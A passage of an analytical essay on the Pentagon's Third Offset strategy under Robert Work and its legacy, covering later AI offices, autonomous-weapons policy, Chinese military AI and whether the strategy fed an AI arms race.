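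One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir denied there was any evidence of a fault in its software. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In June, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

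These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record, and a person in a hurry can approve it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven suggested the school as a target.

### The 2018 strategy and Work's influence

After Work left in July 2017, his successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the Third Offset panel once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. James Mattis, defense secretary since January 2017, dropped the "Third Offset" label. He had told Selva that it was a method for getting new capabilities, not a strategy.

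Mattis kept much of the content. His National Defense Strategy, published in January 2018, put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, warned that the US military advantage was eroding, and listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Grant sees a "direct line" from Work's efforts to this document and says that much of it came out of conversations between Work and Mattis, who overlapped for six months. Elbridge Colby, then a senior Pentagon strategy official, told the RAND historians that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset", although he thought the new strategy was broader and less focused on technology. Colby was in a good position to know, but he was not a detached witness, since Work had called him a friend in the December 2015 speech.

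Gentile and colleagues think it is too early to say whether the Third Offset has offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, or ever will. They count it a success on their other two tests, shaping the 2018 strategy and bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley. Their judgment about Silicon Valley is hard to reconcile with their own account of Google, though the survival of DIUx supports it. They are more careful than Grant about the 2018 strategy, conceding that nobody can show a direct link between it and the Third Offset and that the change might have come without Work.

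The study relies heavily on interviews with participants, as it acknowledges, and several of the documents it uses came from their private files. People who spent years on a project are likely to remember it as important. A Pentagon history office sponsored the study, and Wormuth, who had once dreaded her panel's meetings, was by then the director of the RAND program that produced it. None of this makes the history wrong, and the study states that it is not an audit.

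The Pentagon had other reasons to change its mind about China and Russia. Russia had seized Crimea, and China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea. Winnefeld, Carter and some intelligence officials were already coming to the same view in 2014, and the Trump administration was more willing than Obama's to treat China as a competitor. Work probably sped up the change and gave it a vocabulary and a trained group of supporters. Even without him, the Pentagon would probably have stopped treating China as a partner by 2018.

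### AI offices, rules and drones

Work's influence is easier to trace in the Pentagon's first AI office. At the one panel meeting that Patrick Shanahan chaired, members briefed him on Maven and on why AI should be a priority. Harris believes this led to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan established in June 2018. That is one participant's view, but the choice of director supports it, since Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation) came from Maven. The Pentagon's first AI strategy, also completed in 2018, made the center responsible for spreading AI through the department.

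Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, Work was vice chair, and Bajraktari ran the staff. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work's role links him directly to that recommendation, though he was one of 15 commissioners and no longer held office.

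The link to the Third Offset is weaker in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. He ordered the department to become "AI-first" and set up seven fast-moving projects, including one to develop new ways of fighting with AI. Work would have recognized the emphasis on quick experimentation. But another project, GenAI.mil, gives Pentagon staff commercial chatbots, beginning with one from Google, and no such product existed when Work was in office. Commercial progress since then is reason enough for a defense secretary to want an AI strategy, even if there had been no Third Offset.

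Work operated under Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons that he did not write. In November 2012, before the Third Offset, Carter signed the directive that set them. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. A revision in January 2023 kept the human-judgment standard and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The revised directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its new contract with the Pentagon.

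In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds. Replicator closely resembles what Work had wanted. According to Grant, Work thought hypersonic missiles were impressive but too expensive to buy in quantity, and argued for low-cost autonomous systems instead. Carter's Silicon Valley office, by then called the Defense Innovation Unit, managed the program.

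The same office has a leading part in the largest reorganization so far. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon aims to establish it on 1 October 2027 but needs legislation from Congress. Until then a team called Project Agincourt, under the innovation unit's director and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, will try out ways for troops and engineers to improve equipment together. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomy.

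The new command is an attempt to build the kind of organization Work thought was still missing in 2015. But Hegseth presented it as a lesson from Ukraine, where he said the key was a system designed to adapt, not any one type of drone. Even Grant, who gives Work more credit than most, says it was hard to get the Pentagon to focus on cheap autonomous weapons, and that it is starting to do so now largely because of that war.

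## Whether the strategy fed an AI arms race

By the end of 2015, Work was presenting the Third Offset as a response to a competition that other countries had already joined. In his December speech at CNAS, he said that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and cited General Valery Gerasimov's forecast of a fully robotic Russian unit. He then quoted the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy, which had concluded that the United States was in the competition "whether we like it or not" and should prepare to dominate it.

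Much of this evidence concerned plans. Work said US intelligence suggested that adversaries were "contemplating" a move to AI and autonomy, not that they had made one. His evidence from eastern Ukraine was firmer. Russian units there were using small drones to find targets, and Ukrainian commanders said that artillery hit them within minutes of their coming up on the radio. That showed how fast a battle network could be, but Work gave no example of a Russian weapon choosing its own target. He also cited a bank's advice to businesses, that early adopters of AI would gain an advantage and latecomers would lose ground, and said it applied directly to military competition. The comparison leaves out that a military adopting AI early, unlike a company buying robots, may make its competitors fear an attack.

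Work assumed that rivals would copy whatever succeeded. He said in January that no advantage would last, and in December that he was willing to have many "fast followers" as long as the United States was a "fast leader". He also wanted the Pentagon to control what rivals could see, to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". His Cold War precedent was Assault Breaker, which he said had shaken Soviet leaders after they held a large exercise based on what they thought it could do. At a later Washington Post event, covered in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he gave the current example of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which had worked mostly out of sight until the Pentagon began to publicize it.

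A weapon can deter only those who know about it, but revealing it makes it easier to copy.

### How a plan to deter can prompt imitation

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to be safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose the Pentagon builds a network of drones, missiles and learning machines that can get through China's A2/AD defenses. Its purpose, as Work told Eliason, is to restore deterrence and make a major war less likely. But Chinese planners rely on those defenses to keep American forces away from their coast, so the network makes China easier to attack. Work gave them some reason to worry when he said American deterrence assumes the ability to cross an ocean and "exert our will on any opponent".

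China's planners then have to guess how good the network is. They can count ships in satellite photographs, but the photographs won't show whether a software update has made a missile better at finding ships. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued in an essay for the Hoover Institution in about 2019 that AI often improves weapons in ways outsiders cannot easily observe, which encourages each side to overestimate the other and spend more. Work's secrecy would make the guessing harder, as he intended when he said he wanted competitors to "wonder what's behind the black curtain". A cautious Chinese planner will assume that the US is hiding a lot and ask for similar weapons, and the Pentagon will then take the rise in Chinese spending as proof that it was right to start.

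Work's way of planning makes that last step more likely. He said the defense program should focus on what potential adversaries could do, "not necessarily intentions". That is prudent for one defense department, but if both sides do it, neither allows for the possibility that the other's motives are defensive.

It is also hard to say where the cycle began. Work thought the Pentagon was responding to Chinese missiles, but since the 1990s China had been responding to American military strength by developing weapons to attack the weak points of American battle networks.

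The argument assumes that both governments mainly want to be safe. If Beijing intends to take Taiwan by force as soon as it can, American restraint would remove an obstacle, and Work's case for deterrence becomes much stronger. Work allowed for both possibilities. He said the Pentagon was still seeking military cooperation and confidence-building measures with China, but he proposed no limits on military AI in the speech.

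### How China read the Third Offset

There is good evidence that the Chinese military paid attention to the Third Offset. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, drew on Chinese military journals, official plans, patents and press reports, and found that researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had tracked it closely and feared a new "generational gap" between their forces and the American ones. They took most of their ideas about human-machine coordination from US writings, including the distinction between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, and a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. That distinction also appeared in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. CNAS published the study, but Kania was not especially favorable to Work's predictions.

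In her Hoover essay, Kania went further and wrote that the American concepts had "evidently intensified" China's search for new directions in military modernization. "Intensified" seems the right word, because a good deal of the Chinese work was older than the Third Offset or had other causes:

- China's 863 Plan, a state research program, was funding intelligent robotics and computing from the 1980s.
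- A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology began work on smarter command systems in 2006. By December 2015, the month of Work's CNAS speech, it had reportedly supplied a new system to some units, at least as an experiment.
- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held high-level seminars about the match, and its Joint Staff Department later cited the victory as proof of what AI could do for commanders.

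The PLA's reaction to AlphaGo was a response to Western AI, but AlphaGo was a company's demonstration and would have happened without Work. PLA researchers were also fascinated by Deep Green, a project to help commanders predict the results of their decisions, but DARPA had run it in the mid-2000s, before Work's speech. Chinese weapons also had domestic roots. Kania (2020) found in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles.

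The PLA uses "intelligentized" to describe warfare in which AI matters as much as information technology does now. In October 2017, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up military intelligentization. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles on the subject, published between October 2017 and December 2020, and found that the PLA imagined a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Since Xi had just endorsed the idea, some of the writers may have been responding to him as much as to Washington. In a 2021 journal article, Kania noted that PLA authors used the term inconsistently, and War on the Rocks described the Chinese military as opaque about its AI strategy and intentions. These articles are therefore better evidence of what officers were discussing than of what the PLA was buying.

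Work, too, thought China was doing more than copying him. In Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages* (2018), he described a Chinese offset with three parts, none of which requires AI: espionage to shorten weapons development, attacks to break up an opponent's whole system, and first strikes to overwhelm defenses.

The Third Offset probably gave Chinese officers useful concepts and a strong argument for funding. China was already modernizing its forces and had a growing AI industry, so it would very likely have pursued military AI anyway, perhaps a little later and with different vocabulary.

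### Would authoritarian states trust machines more?

Work expected American and authoritarian armed forces to use AI differently. At CNAS he hypothesized that regimes which regard people as the weak link will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". As evidence he cited Soviet planners, who had conceived of their own battle network as completely automated. He thought Americans who had grown up with technology in a democracy would do better. If competition forced an authoritarian regime to give its soldiers more initiative, he added, that might make its forces more democratic and help the United States in the long run. His prediction is difficult to test because, on this view, almost any outcome is good for the United States.

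He gave a slightly different reason at the Washington Post event, saying that weapons able to act alone might appeal to authoritarian regimes because a few leaders could keep the power to act to themselves. The United States, he said, would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. Years later he drew the same contrast in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, saying that Western militaries saw AI mainly as a way to help people make better decisions. By then he had an interest in the subject, as the magazine noted that he was listed as chairman of an AI contractor's board.

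Kania examined Work's prediction in 2017 and thought it was too early to judge. She found some support for it in the PLA's habits. Senior Chinese commanders tend to distrust subordinates and bypass the officers in between to direct individual units, so automation might appeal to them. But commanders who distrust their subordinates may also distrust machines. The Communist Party has reasons for caution too. The technology company Tencent, for example, shut down two chatbots that had criticized the Party. Automated systems also often need better-trained people to run them, and training was already one of the PLA's weaknesses.

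By the time of Kania's Hoover essay, the evidence had moved somewhat against Work. She wrote that PLA strategists emphasized human intelligence and called for training people to make decisions with machines, though some of them expected humans to move "outside the loop" eventually. China called for regulation of fully autonomous weapons in a paper to a UN conference in December 2016, but Kania doubted that the PLA would feel bound by it.

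The evidence on Russia is thinner. Work called it remarkably advanced in military robotics, according to Breaking Defense's *We May Be Losing the Race for AI with China* (2020), though he considered China the more dangerous competitor. Advanced robots can still depend on human operators. Russian forces used radio to control the Uran-9, an armed ground robot they tested in Syria, and Russian military researchers reported that operators repeatedly lost contact with it.

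Work may also have been wrong about why states automate. A state may do so because it is short of time or afraid of losing, whatever its leaders think of their soldiers. Ukraine is a democracy, but its drones finish attacks without a radio link because Russia jams the signal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They are writing about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and not about the Third Offset, but their suggestion fits the Soviet case about as well as Work's explanation does.

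### The call for a ban and the commission's answer

On 28 July 2015, six weeks before Work's London speech, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories, who eventually numbered in the thousands, warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". They compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikov rifles, arguing that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials and so would be cheap to mass-produce and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

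The letter was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, not about Work. Its proposed ban would not have covered much of his plan, including a pilot's helmet display and a drone that sends pictures to a helicopter. Work's unmanned wingmen, which would fire under standing orders, were closer to the weapons the letter described.

Later critics have worried as much about haste. Kania warned in her Hoover essay that rivalry could lead both militaries to compromise on safety, and that AI tends to make mistakes no human would make. Even a person who approves every strike can act on a machine's error if it is in the intelligence. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work described a Pentagon wargame in which less experienced officers with AI beat veterans without it. He took this as support for human-machine teaming, but Axios questioned how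 free the people in such a system would be. The result also gives commanders a reason to hurry, because if the advantage of AI is faster planning, an officer who stops to check its advice loses some of that advantage.

Work's AI commission, the NSCAI, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, it argued that countries had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, that compliance would be difficult to verify, and that adversaries would not comply. The commission wrote in its final report that Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). In its chapter on autonomous weapons, the NSCAI still endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take life, but said the kind of involvement would depend partly on how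 much time there was.

The commission's best argument is that compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. The difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. The prediction that rivals would cheat is a weaker argument against any treaty. A Human Rights Watch expert quoted by Common Dreams objected to "if we don't build it, they will" thinking, and cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that opposition from some major powers need not be decisive. Those weapons are easier to identify than software, though, so the precedent is limited.

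Work also made a moral case for autonomous weapons. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports him saying that they were expected to make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce casualties. Just Security replied that there might instead be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly. Work's argument is also hard to reconcile with his earlier promise never to give a machine lethal authority. The moral case depends on machines making fewer fatal mistakes than people, and if they do, keeping that promise would mean more deaths.

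### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Arms races usually involve rivals expanding their forces or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, Work's former colleague at CNAS, argued in 2021 that military AI did not meet that definition. Spending on it was a small part of defense budgets, and AI was a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still thought the competition was dangerous, particularly if people who believed in a race cut corners on testing. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, had objected in 2019 that calling the competition an arms race misdescribes AI and can itself make that competition worse. Kania similarly called the term "inadequate and incomplete", but said AI could still worsen the security dilemma.

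Judged by its budget, the Third Offset was not much of an arms race. The Pentagon's 2017 request for the strategy was well under 1 percent of the defense budget, and it covered much more than AI.

Some newer researchers are more willing to use the term "arms race". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call arms race dynamics "already observable". They argue that smaller wars speed up military competition because militaries test AI on the battlefield and others see what works, and they describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging such knowledge. They are not discussing Work's strategy, and the process they describe doesn't depend on one, since armies can learn directly from successful drones in Ukraine.

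Recent research on the race to superintelligence may not carry over to the Third Offset. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this race is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A reliable way for the states to check on each other could therefore stop the race. *The Manhattan Trap* bases this argument on how catastrophic a superintelligence race would be, even for the winner. It is much less clear that a government would see a better drone swarm that way, and the paper says the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Work's claim that the competition had already begun may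 therefore have been right about drones and battle networks but still be a poor guide to superintelligence.

### How long a fast leader can stay ahead

Work was relaxed about followers as long as the United States kept leading, but he later doubted that it would. FedScoop reported that, as co-chair of the AI commission, he told an audience he couldn't shake the feeling that "we're losing ground to our competitors". In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said that American technical predominance was under severe threat from China, the first such threat since the Second World War.

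Catching up with the leaders in AI has since become cheaper. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes how Chinese firms use distillation, training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's outputs, so it works even when the American company keeps the model secret. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable imitation for $600, although the researchers started from a model that Meta had already paid to train. On one public leaderboard, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*. Elbaum considers distillation a major cause of this narrowing.

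Elbaum is writing about the Pentagon's dependence on commercial AI, not about Work, but the finding weakens the idea of a fast leader. If a rival can copy a model from its answers, selling access to it gives away part of the lead. The leaderboard overstates the military consequences because it compares chatbots, not working battle networks. Elbaum acknowledges that armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy these models, so Work could still be right that organization would decide who gained the edge.

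As a remedy, Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaisons inside the leading AI companies and giving the department exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. This might give American forces some time. But Chinese planners would know the Pentagon was using models they could not examine, and would have to guess what those models could do.
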